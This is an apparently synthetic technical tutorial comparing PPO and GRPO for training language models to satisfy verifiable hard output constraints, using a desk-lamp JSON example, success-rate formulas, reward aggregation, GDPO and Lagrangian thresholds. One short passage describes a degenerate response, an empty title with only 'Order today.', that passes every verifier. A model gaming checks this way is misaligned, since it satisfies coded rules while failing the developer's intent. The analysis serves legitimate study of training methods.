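# Reinforcement learning for enforcing hard output constraints in language models: PPO and group-relative methods compared

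## What hard constraints are and how PPO and GRPO train a model to meet them

A hard constraint on a language model's output is a requirement that the output either meets or fails, such as valid JSON, a word limit or a ban on a phrase. Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to meet such constraints. The model writes responses, a program checks them, and training makes responses like the ones that passed more likely. Two widely used algorithms for this are proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO, 2024). They differ mainly in how they measure whether a response did better or worse than expected.

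Take a prompt from an online shop. It asks for a description of a desk lamp and sets four conditions. The answer must be a JSON object with exactly two keys, "title" and "text"; the text may have at most 20 words; the word "cheap" must not appear; and the text must end with "Order today." Suppose the model writes this:

```
{"title": "Arc Desk Lamp", "text": "A slim steel lamp with three brightness levels and a cheap, easily replaced bulb. Order today."}
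```

The JSON parses, the text has 16 words and the ending is right, but the shop can't publish it because it contains the forbidden word. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) write in *MDP-GRPO* that one broken constraint often makes an otherwise good response unusable in settings such as legal templates and software tools that read a model's output directly.

### Verifiers and the two success rates

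A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a response meets a constraint. The lamp prompt needs only a JSON parser, a word counter and two string searches. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) classifies a constraint as hard if a script can check it, such as a JSON format, three bullet points or exactly 100 words, and as soft if someone has to judge it, such as an emotional tone. In *VerIF* (2025), code was the more accurate verifier for hard constraints (length, format, keywords), while a language model was more accurate for soft ones (style, content).

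Writing even a simple script means deciding whether "cheaper" counts as the forbidden word and whether "easy-to-clean" is one word or three. Training pushes the model towards the rules as coded, even where they differ from what the shop intended.

For each constraint the verifier returns 1 or 0, and *Instructions are all you need* (2025) uses exactly this number as the reward for a hard constraint. A prompt with several constraints then needs a rule for adding up the results. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) counts an instruction as followed only if the output meets every constraint in it. Averaged over many prompts, that strict rule gives the hard success rate (HSR), the share of prompts whose response meets every constraint. The soft success rate (SSR) is the average fraction of constraints met per prompt. Suppose there are $N$ prompts, prompt $i$ carries $k_i$ constraints, and the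 response to it meets $m_i$ of them. Then

$$\text{HSR} = \frac{\text{number of prompts with } m_i = k_i}{N}, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{m_i}{k_i}.$$

A response that misses even one constraint adds nothing to the hard success rate. Suppose a model answers three prompts with four constraints each, and its responses meet four, three and two of them. Only the first response meets all four, so the hard success rate is 33%. The soft success rate is (1 + 0.75 + 0.5)/3, or 75%. Another model that meets three of the four constraints every time also has a soft success rate of 75%, but its hard success rate is zero.

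The gap can be large. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, on a test set of 500 multi-constraint prompts before training it further. Its soft success rate was 54.8% and its hard success rate was 18.8%.

Other papers use close relatives of these measures under different names. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, defined a hard and a soft satisfaction rate for sets of prompts that all carry the same number of constraints, from one to five. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), the paper behind the benchmark IFEval, reports prompt-level accuracy, which matches the hard success rate, and instruction-level accuracy, which pools all constraints before taking the percentage. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with many constraints. If a model meets the only constraint on one prompt and two of four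 on another, the soft success rate is 75% and the pooled accuracy 60%. (The "soft" in soft success rate has nothing to do with soft constraints. The rate gives partial credit per prompt, and each constraint underneath it can still be hard.)

### What it means to enforce a constraint

People use "enforce" for three goals. The least demanding is to make outputs more likely to comply. The developer rewards compliance during training and accepts whatever compliance rate results.

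A stricter goal is to keep the average violation rate under a threshold $d$. The developer assigns a cost of 1 to a response that breaks the constraint and 0 to one that meets it, and requires the expected cost to stay below $d$. The average cost is the fraction of responses that break the constraint, so $d = 0.01$ means that at most one response in a hundred may break it. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, set targets of this kind and train the model to meet them using Lagrange multipliers, which are penalty weights that rise while the model breaks a constraint too often.

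Even when each constraint's violation rate is within its threshold, the share of responses that violate at least one constraint can be higher than any of those thresholds. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) shows that, for agents that must avoid unsafe states, the probability of at least one violation is no larger than the expected number of violations. The same reasoning applies to several constraints on one text. If each of the lamp prompt's four constraints has a violation rate of 1%, up to 4% of the descriptions may be unusable.

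The strictest goal is a guarantee for every output, which Wachi and colleagues express as a constraint that holds with probability 1. A limit on the average can be much weaker. In a toy problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent collects one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time it goes left, and stops collecting both once it goes right. If damage may never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If damage may only *average* five units, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each turn. A sixth of its runs then end with no damage, and about 13% end with more than ten units. Similarly, a language model with a 1% violation rate could fail occasionally across all prompts, or every time on one rare type of prompt.

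Reward training aims to raise compliance or cap the violation rate. It can't guarantee compliance, because a language model assigns every token (a word or piece of a word) some probability above zero. Training can make "cheap" less likely to appear in a lamp description, but can't rule it out. *Think Inside the JSON* (2025) contrasts relying on a model to choose the right format with forcing it to do so through constrained decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes constrained decoding as software masking every token that would break a formal grammar.

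### From a verifier's score to a change in the model

When verifiers supply the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. The language model is the policy, a probability distribution over responses, which it generates one token at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A response is one complete output sampled from the policy.

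The difficulty is that a verifier has no useful slope. A tiny change in the model's weights doesn't make a word count slightly more correct, so there is nothing to differentiate. The policy gradient gets around this by sampling responses and asking how to make the good ones more likely:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $x$ the prompt and $y_t$ the token at position $t$. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely, and that the number multiplying it measures how good the outcome was. That number is the advantage, $A_t$, which is how much better the response or token did than a baseline. A positive advantage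 makes the token more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation differentiates only the model's probabilities, so the verifier can be any program.

Subtracting a good baseline from the reward reduces the noise in training, which is considerable when rewards are only 0 or 1. If the model already succeeds on a prompt 95% of the time, we learn little from one more success and much more from a failure. With a baseline of 0.95, the success has an advantage of 0.05 and the failure −0.95, which roughly reflects that difference. The subtraction doesn't bias the result as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the token being evaluated. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so a constant added to every reward pushes them all up at once and cancels out in expectation.

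### One PPO step

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and video games. PPO is usually applied to language models as follows.

Training starts by freezing a copy of the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which generates responses to a batch of prompts. The training code stores the probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$ gave each token it generated. The verifier then scores each finished response, and the code assigns the score to the last token because the result isn't known until then.

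Every token also carries a KL penalty. KL divergence is a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning began. In PPO the penalty is part of the reward: each token loses

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. The reason to want such a penalty becomes obvious from a response like this one to the lamp prompt:

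```
{"title": "", "text": "Order today."}
```

This output passes all four checks. The reference model would rarely produce it, so a policy that starts producing it regularly receives a large KL penalty, which may be the only term in the objective that discourages it.

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the critic (or value model), which it trains alongside the policy. The critic takes the prompt and the text so far and predicts the reward still to come. In the simplest version, a token's advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction just before that token.

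Most implementations use a more flexible formula, generalized advantage estimation, with a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ it reduces to the simple version. At $\lambda = 0$ a token's advantage is its immediate reward plus the change it causes in the critic's prediction. For the faulty lamp description, suppose the reward is 1 only if all four constraints hold, there is no KL penalty, and the critic predicts 0.25 until the word "cheap" appears and 0 from then on. At $\lambda = 0$, "cheap" gets an advantage of −0.25 and every other token gets 0, so only the word that caused the failure is penalized. At $\lambda = 1$, "cheap" and everything before it get −0.25, and the tokens after it get 0. Low values of $\lambda$ locate the mistake better if the critic is right, but otherwise they build its errors into the update.

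With the advantages in hand, PPO updates the policy, and usually takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step the policy no longer matches the copy that wrote the responses, so PPO tracks the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ and maximizes

$$L_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)\right].$$

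This clipping discourages large policy updates. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. The token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability rises above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. The clip works in only one direction, so when a token with a positive advantage has become *less* likely, the minimum preserves its gradient and the update can still correct the mistake. The clip is not a hard limit, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can still push a probability past these thresholds.

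Finally, training adjusts the critic to reduce its squared prediction error, and the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

### One GRPO step

GRPO removes the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper on mathematical reasoning that introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for this. The critic is typically about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to train it to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

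In its place GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, a group of size $G$, and compares them with each other. If the verifier gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response gets this same number. The rest looks familiar. Take PPO's clipped term (the minimum inside $L_{\text{PPO}}$) at each token of response $i$, with $A_i$ as the advantage, and call the average over those tokens $\ell_i$. GRPO then maximizes

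$$L_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_G}{G}\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The ratio and the clip inside each $\ell_i$ come from PPO, but the KL penalty is now a separate term rather than part of the reward. Lambert observes that many developers who train on verifiable rewards turn the penalty off. The verifiers are then the only part of the formula that can discourage the empty lamp description.

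### The same four responses under both algorithms

Let the policy write four responses to the lamp prompt. One meets all four constraints and the other three each break something, so with an all-or-nothing reward the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The group mean is 0.25. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, define GRPO with the population standard deviation, which here is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The compliant response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by $G-1$, produces 1.5 and −0.5 instead.)

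If PPO uses the same responses and a critic that predicts 0.25 at every token, with $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty, each token's advantage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 in a response with reward 1 and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 in a response with reward 0.

| Response | Reward | GRPO advantage | PPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all four constraints | 1 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| Each of the three that break one or more | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 |

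Each GRPO number is 2.31 times its counterpart in the other column because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Both algorithms encourage the same responses in the same proportions.

GRPO's group mean includes the response being evaluated, contrary to the earlier rule for baselines, but Lambert shows that before the division this only makes the step slightly smaller. Comparing each response with only the other three gives advantages of 1 and −1/3, while using the group mean gives three quarters of that, 0.75 and −0.25. For a group of $G$ responses, the factor is $(G-1)/G$.

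The two methods therefore assign different advantages when the critic does something other than predict the group's average. The critic may do better, as with the one that reacted to the word "cheap". GRPO cannot single out that word. It gives the same advantage of −0.58 to the correct brackets, the correct ending and the harmless "slim steel lamp", and these undeserved penalties average out only over many samples, as those pieces also appear in compliant responses. The critic may also do worse. If it predicts 0.8 on a prompt where the policy succeeds a quarter of the time, the compliant response gets an advantage of 0.2 and each failure gets −0.8. At $\lambda = 1$ this error doesn't bias the expected gradient, but it adds noise on every prompt the critic misjudges. Shen and colleagues warn that critics tend to become poorly calibrated under the sparse or binary rewards that verifiers produce.

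GRPO's baseline also has errors, because it is estimated from a small sample. If the true success rate is 25%, the mean of four responses has a standard error of about 0.22, nearly as large as the rate itself. With sixteen responses, the standard error is about 0.11. If all four responses fail, their rewards are identical and GRPO learns nothing from the group, while PPO with its critic at 0.25 still assigns each failure an advantage of −0.25.

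GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, so comparing the two on hard constraints is mainly a comparison of their baselines. PPO predicts its baseline with a network, while GRPO computes one from a small group of fresh samples. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation and applies the KL penalty in a different place. These differences can confound an experiment, as can the resources each method needs. With a budget of 1,024 responses, PPO covers 1,024 different prompts if it samples one response for each, while GRPO covers only 256 if it samples groups of four. But PPO needs memory and computation to train a second large network throughout training.

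## Mathematical analysis of combining several constraints into one reward

PPO and GRPO both need a single number for each response, but a prompt with several constraints produces one result per constraint. Write $c_k(y) = 1$ if response $y$ meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, set out three ways of turning $K$ such results into one reward:

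$$r_{\text{all}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} c_k, \qquad r_{\text{rate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k, \qquad r_{w} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k c_k \quad (w_k > 0).$$

The all-pass reward is 1 only if every constraint holds. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of constraints that hold, and the weighted sum counts some constraints more than others. All three are highest only for a fully compliant response, but they lead to different rankings of the other responses. Yamashita and colleagues use three programs, each run on three tests. The weights in the last column (1, 1 and 3) are arbitrary examples.

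| Program | Tests passed | All-pass | Pass-rate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first, second | 0 | 2/3 | 2 |
| B | third | 0 | 1/3 | 3 |
| C | first | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

Only the ranking of A above C needs no judgement, because A passes every test C passes and one more. The all-pass reward does not rank A above C. The pass-rate reward does, and it also ranks A above B, while the weighted sum ranks B first.

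The average all-pass reward over the policy's responses is the hard success rate, and the average pass-rate reward is the soft success rate. Training on the pass-rate reward therefore optimizes the soft success rate, but the online shop needs a high hard success rate.

If the soft success rate on a prompt with $K$ constraints is $s$, the hard success rate is between $1 - K(1-s)$ and $s$. With five constraints and $s = 0.95$, the hard success rate is at least 75%, but at $s = 0.8$ the lower limit is zero. The gap between the two rates can be wider with more constraints, as Yamashita and colleagues found in a toy task. A small policy filled in a program that had to print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a third for multiples of both, and each program was checked on 60 inputs. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained using GRPO with the pass-rate reward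 passed 98% of the checks on average, but had a 0.03% chance of passing the check for 33, the only input divisible by both.

In *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) drew sets of 128 responses from a pool written by 15 models. To hold the average fixed, they kept only sets that met about 68% of their constraints. Full success was more common in sets that met the different constraints at similar rates, which makes sense because the hard success rate can never exceed the rate of the constraint that the policy meets least often.

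### How often a group contains a full success

The all-pass reward has the right target, but it is sparse. Suppose a policy meets each of five constraints with probability 0.6, independently. It meets all five with probability $0.6^5 \approx 0.078$. The chance that a group of eight responses contains no full success is

$$(1 - 0.078)^8 \approx 0.52,$$

so GRPO learns nothing from about half of its groups. With $G = 16$ the figure falls to about 27%, at twice the cost in responses.

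Correlation between constraints can change these numbers substantially. If the policy either meets all five constraints or breaks all five, full success has probability 0.6, and only 0.07% of groups of eight contain no full success. If the constraints conflict, as a tight word limit does with a long list of required keywords, the probability of full success can fall to zero even though the policy still meets each constraint 60% of the time.

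Yamashita and colleagues report that, before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct met every constraint on 56.1% of prompts with one constraint, and on 29.9%, 18.5%, 7.4% and 3.7% of prompts with two, three, four and five. If the model met each constraint independently with probability 0.561, the rates for two to five constraints would be 31.5%, 17.7%, 9.9% and 5.6%. Assuming independence therefore predicts the rates fairly well up to three constraints and overestimates them beyond that, though prompts with more constraints may simply contain harder ones.

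Variation between prompts matters more. The success rate across all these prompts was 27.1%. If every prompt had that rate, only 8% of groups of eight would lack a full success, but about 65% of the groups that Yamashita and colleagues sampled from the untrained model lacked one. Another 17.4% consisted entirely of full successes, so GRPO could learn from the all-pass reward in only the remaining 17.7%. The model was nearly always right on some prompts and nearly always wrong on others, and larger groups help little with either kind.

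The pass-rate reward gave a signal in 47.7% of the same groups. The extra 30 percentage points are groups with no full success whose responses failed to different degrees. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether updates from such groups lead towards full success. They took 392 programming tasks on which no sampled program passed every test, applied one small GRPO update using the pass-rate reward, and found that the likelihood of a known correct solution barely changed. They also had a language model compare each program with the correct solution. On 57% of the tasks, a program it judged to have a fundamentally wrong approach received a positive advantage while one it judged to need only a small fix received a negative one, and the resulting updates partly cancelled each other.

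Partial success is probably a better guide for text constraints than for code. All tests of a program depend on one algorithm, whereas a lamp description with one forbidden word is usually one edit away from being usable. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a reward for each constraint met gives equal credit to easy and hard constraints, and the policy satisfies the easy ones by chance far more often. *Replay Failures as Successes* calls the strict reward sparse and the fractional one ambiguous.

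### What group normalization discards

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the advantages. This leads to three faults that Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues describe for multi-constraint prompts.

If all rewards are equal, every deviation from the mean is zero. The group gives no signal, whether all its responses are perfect or all are useless. (Code usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the result is zero instead of an error.)

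Normalization also scales small reward differences up to a standard size. Suppose a prompt has five constraints and four responses with pass rates of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.087, so the advantages are −0.58 for the first three responses and 1.73 for the fourth. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages, because multiplying them by 0.2 and adding 0.8 produces the first set. In general, if one response beats $G - 1$ equal ones by any margin, its advantage is $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 for a group of eight and 3.9 for a group of sixteen. A single verifier error in an otherwise uniform group produces an advantage of the same magnitude.

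Finally, group normalization removes the absolute level of success. Pass rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 produce the same advantages of −0.58 and 1.73, even though the best response here still breaks three constraints.

I don't think the inflation is always harmful. Going from four constraints to five makes a useless response usable, so an advantage of 1.73 for the response that does so is arguably what a developer wants. But GRPO gives the same boost for going from one constraint to two. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues propose several changes, including a second advantage that measures each response against a fixed standard.

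### Normalizing each constraint separately

Summing the constraint rewards loses information before any normalization. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRLa*, a paper on image captioning, that when rewards are summed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total reward and on the other responses in the group. A lamp description with broken JSON and one with a forbidden word therefore get the same advantage if neither violates any other constraint.

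Normalization can also give different totals the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two responses and two constraints. The first response meets neither constraint. If the second meets one, the totals are (0, 1), and if it meets both, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases (with the sample standard deviation), although the second response meets every constraint only in the latter.

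Their remedy, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), reverses the order. It normalizes the results for each constraint within the group and only then adds them:

$$A_i^{(k)} = \frac{c_k(y_i) - \text{mean}_j\, c_k(y_j)}{\text{std}_j\, c_k(y_j)}, \qquad A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k A_i^{(k)}.$$

A constraint contributes zero when all responses score the same on it. GDPO then normalizes the sums across the whole training batch so that advantages don't grow with the number of constraints. With equal weights, the sums in the two-response example before batch normalization are as follows.

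| Constraints met by the two responses | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None; one | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| None; both | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One; both | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| One each, different constraints | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the second row, the second response scores higher on both constraints, so its advantages add up. In the last row, each response scores higher on a different constraint, and the advantages cancel. Liu and colleagues also mention a case with three responses, where the first two meet one constraint and the third meets the other, and write that GDPO yields non-zero advantages. This is true for each constraint separately, but with equal weights the sum is again zero. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the first two rows, giving advantages of ±0.5 in the first and ±1 in the second.

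GDPO changes the ranking of responses as well as the distances between them. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO effectively weights each reward on each prompt by the inverse of its standard deviation within the group. With four responses and binary rewards, this hardly matters, because the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever it isn't zero. With sixteen responses, it ranges from 0.25, when a single response differs from the rest, to 0.52 at an even split. Suppose only one response meets a rarely met constraint, but it breaks two others that half the group meets. Its GDPO advantage is 1.81, while a response that meets those two and misses the rare one gets 1.69. The pass-rate reward would reverse that ranking. GDPO's weighting favours difficult constraints, which may be what training needs, but GDPO has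 no term for meeting all the constraints at once.

Overlapping constraints complicate the weights further. If the shop checks "valid JSON" and "exactly two keys" separately, a missing bracket fails both checks and counts twice. Olaleye and colleagues tried removing the overlap mathematically before adding the advantages. With two rewards weighted 1 and 0.3, this correction turns the smaller weight negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In one of their mathematics experiments, training then reduced the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

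### PPO with the same rewards

PPO receives the same totals, so it also treats a broken bracket and a forbidden word alike if they carry the same penalty. But it doesn't rescale each prompt's rewards by their spread. With a critic that predicts 0.85, pass rates of 0.8 and 1.0 give advantages of −0.05 and 0.15, much smaller than the −0.25 and 0.75 in the earlier lamp example. Many PPO implementations normalize advantages, but typically across a batch, which preserves their relative sizes between prompts. An accurate critic subtracts the absolute level of success, just as a group mean does. If every response scores 0.8 and the critic predicts 0.8, PPO gets no learning signal either.

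The clearest difference appears when every response fails. Let the critic predict $v$ at every token, with an all-pass reward, $\lambda = 1$ and no KL penalty. Each failure then has an advantage of $-v$, where GRPO would assign zero. To see what these updates are worth, let $p$ be the policy's probability of full success on the prompt and split PPO's expected first gradient step into the parts that come from failed and successful responses:

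$$\underbrace{v\,\nabla_\theta\, p}_{\text{failures}} \; + \; \underbrace{(1 - v)\,\nabla_\theta\, p}_{\text{successes}} \; = \; \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

Failures carry information on average, since making them less likely makes success more likely. But when success is very rare, $\nabla_\theta\, p$ is normally tiny too. Lowering the probability of a few failed lamp descriptions shifts probability to everything else the model might write, and nearly all of that also fails, so the update moves the model away from the sampled text but hardly towards a compliant answer.

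This signal also fades, because PPO retrains the critic after each batch, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. If every return is 0 and each round of training closes a fifth of the gap between the critic's prediction and the return, a prediction of 0.25 falls below 0.03 after ten rounds. PPO then has roughly the same problem as GRPO when every response in a group fails.

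### Locating the token that broke a constraint

Unlike a group average, a critic could still single out the token that broke a constraint, as in the earlier example with "cheap". Under an all-pass reward, the ideal critic predicts the probability that the current policy will complete the text so far without breaking any constraint. *TPPO* (2026) expresses PPO's advantage at $\lambda = 1$ in terms of the changes in this prediction from one token to the next. With no reward before the end, the changes over a whole response add up to the final reward minus the critic's initial prediction, so an ideal critic divides this total credit among the tokens responsible for it.

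How well this works depends on the constraint and the reward. The critic's prediction drops sharply at a forbidden word. With a word limit, it falls gradually as the description gets longer, because failure is already likely before the twenty-first word breaks the limit. If a lamp description contains "cheap" and later omits "Order today.", the prediction of a critic trained on the all-pass reward falls to zero at "cheap" and can't fall further for the missing ending. With the pass-rate reward, the prediction can fall for both mistakes, because the ending is still worth a quarter of the reward.

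Learning such a critic is difficult when the reward arrives only at the end. With $\lambda = 1$, the training target for every position in a failed response is 0, including the positions before anything went wrong. The critic has to learn from many responses that "slim steel lamp" was harmless and "cheap" was not. Measuring the value of a single unfinished text directly requires many completions. If the true chance of success is 25%, it takes 75 separate completions to estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and ordinary PPO uses one. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) used 256 completions per position for its measurements. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that VinePPO, which replaces the critic's estimates with extra completions, becomes computationally demanding as responses get longer.

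In practice, critics often fail to detect where a response goes wrong. *SPPO* (2026) plotted a critic's predictions along correct and incorrect reasoning and found that the two separated only near the end, so credit depended more on a token's position than on its contribution. *TPPO* likewise found that standard critics fail to track how value changes between tokens, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes PPO's token-level credit as fine-grained but noisy. All three studied reasoning, where a flawed step can look plausible. Constraints such as forbidden words should be easier for a critic because the violation is visible in the text.

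GRPO also provides some token-level credit. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all its responses begin with the same tokens, the updates to those tokens cancel, leaving a net update only where the responses diverge. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* argues that this kind of cancellation provides hidden credit assignment that accumulates over successive updates. The cancellation is exact only while the preceding text is identical, so it weakens as the responses diverge.

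### Whether GRPO raises the probability of success

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved that GRPO with a binary reward raises the probability of success above that of the reference model. The result fits the all-pass reward directly, but not the pass-rate reward. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the reference model's success probability on a prompt and $p_n$ the policy's after $n$ rounds of training. Mroueh's formula is easiest to read in terms of odds, $p/(1-p)$:

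$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \varepsilon}}\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate after every round is higher than the reference model's. However, it need not rise steadily or reach 1. For the policy with five independent constraints, where $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.078$, and with $\beta = 1$, the success rate rises to 0.78 in the first round, falls to 0.48 and then 0.38, and settles near 0.39. A weaker penalty raises the level at which it settles.

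The proof assumes that $p_{\text{ref}}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, that training penalizes divergence from the reference model, and that there is no clipping. It also assumes that GRPO uses the exact success probability rather than a group estimate, and that each round finds the best possible policy. Even then, Mroueh guarantees convergence only if the process starts close enough to a stable value and $\beta$ is large enough. Another theorem allows imperfect optimization if the total error stays small. If $p_{\text{ref}} = 0$, success stays at zero. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, but success on prompts that the reference model never solved hardly changed.

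By the same analysis, the optimal policy with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every compliant response by the same factor, so an empty lamp description stays as rare relative to a proper one as it was in the reference model.

None of this gives GRPO an advantage in principle over PPO. PPO's goal is to maximize the plain all-pass reward under a KL penalty, which multiplies the reference odds by $\exp(1/\beta)$, also greater than 1. For $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.078$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives a success probability of 0.19, compared with 0.39 for GRPO. GRPO's is higher because it divides by a standard deviation that is at most 0.5 for a binary reward, which makes the reward at least twice as large relative to the penalty. An experiment that uses the same $\beta$ for both algorithms therefore holds PPO closer to the reference model.

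## Setting violation thresholds with Lagrange multipliers

So far the reward has come from the constraints alone. The shop also wants its descriptions to sell lamps, and a developer who adds a quality score to the reward has to decide how heavily to penalize a broken constraint relative to quality. If the penalty is small, the model can get a higher reward by breaking a constraint, but if it is large, quality hardly affects training. With a Lagrangian method, the developer instead sets a limit on the violation rate, and the algorithm learns the penalty during training.

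Suppose another model rates each description's quality, $r(y)$, from 0 to 1. On constraint $k$ a response has a cost of $1 - c_k(y)$, which is 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 if it meets it. With a threshold $d_k$ for each constraint, the problem is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[1 - c_k(y)] \le d_k \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K.$$

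The Lagrangian puts the thresholds into the objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, m) = \mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\,\bigl(q_k(\theta) - d_k\bigr), \qquad m_k \ge 0.$$

Each $m_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier. (Most papers write $\lambda$, but here that denotes a PPO setting.) The policy maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ and the multipliers minimize it. If a violation rate is above its threshold, the minimizing multiplier grows without limit, so no such policy can be a solution. If the rate is below its threshold, the minimizing multiplier is zero and the penalty disappears.

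Training alternates between two updates. The policy update holds the multipliers fixed and takes a PPO or GRPO step on the reward $r(y) - \sum_k m_k (1 - c_k(y))$. The multiplier update then measures the violation rate $\hat q_k$ in the latest batch and sets

$$m_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; m_k + \eta\,(\hat q_k - d_k)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Here is the multiplier for the forbidden word "cheap", with a threshold of 5%, $\eta = 2$ and invented violation rates.

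| Step | Violation rate | Excess over 5% | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | +25 points | +0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 24% | +19 points | +0.38 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 15% | +10 points | +0.20 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 8% | +3 points | +0.06 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 3% | −2 points | −0.04 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 2% | −3 points | −0.06 | 1.04 |

The multiplier keeps rising at steps 3 and 4 even though violations are falling, because the rate is still above the threshold. It starts to fall only after the rate drops below 5%, and then slowly, so the policy overshoots. As the penalty shrinks, violations can rise back above the threshold and the cycle repeats.

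### PPO-Lagrangian

The practice of combining these updates with PPO comes from robotics research. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for agents that must avoid dangerous mistakes while learning, and compared several algorithms on simulated control tasks. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) cites that paper for PPO-Lagrangian. *BeaverTails* (July 2023) applied the algorithm to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and reported lower harm scores and higher helpfulness scores afterwards.

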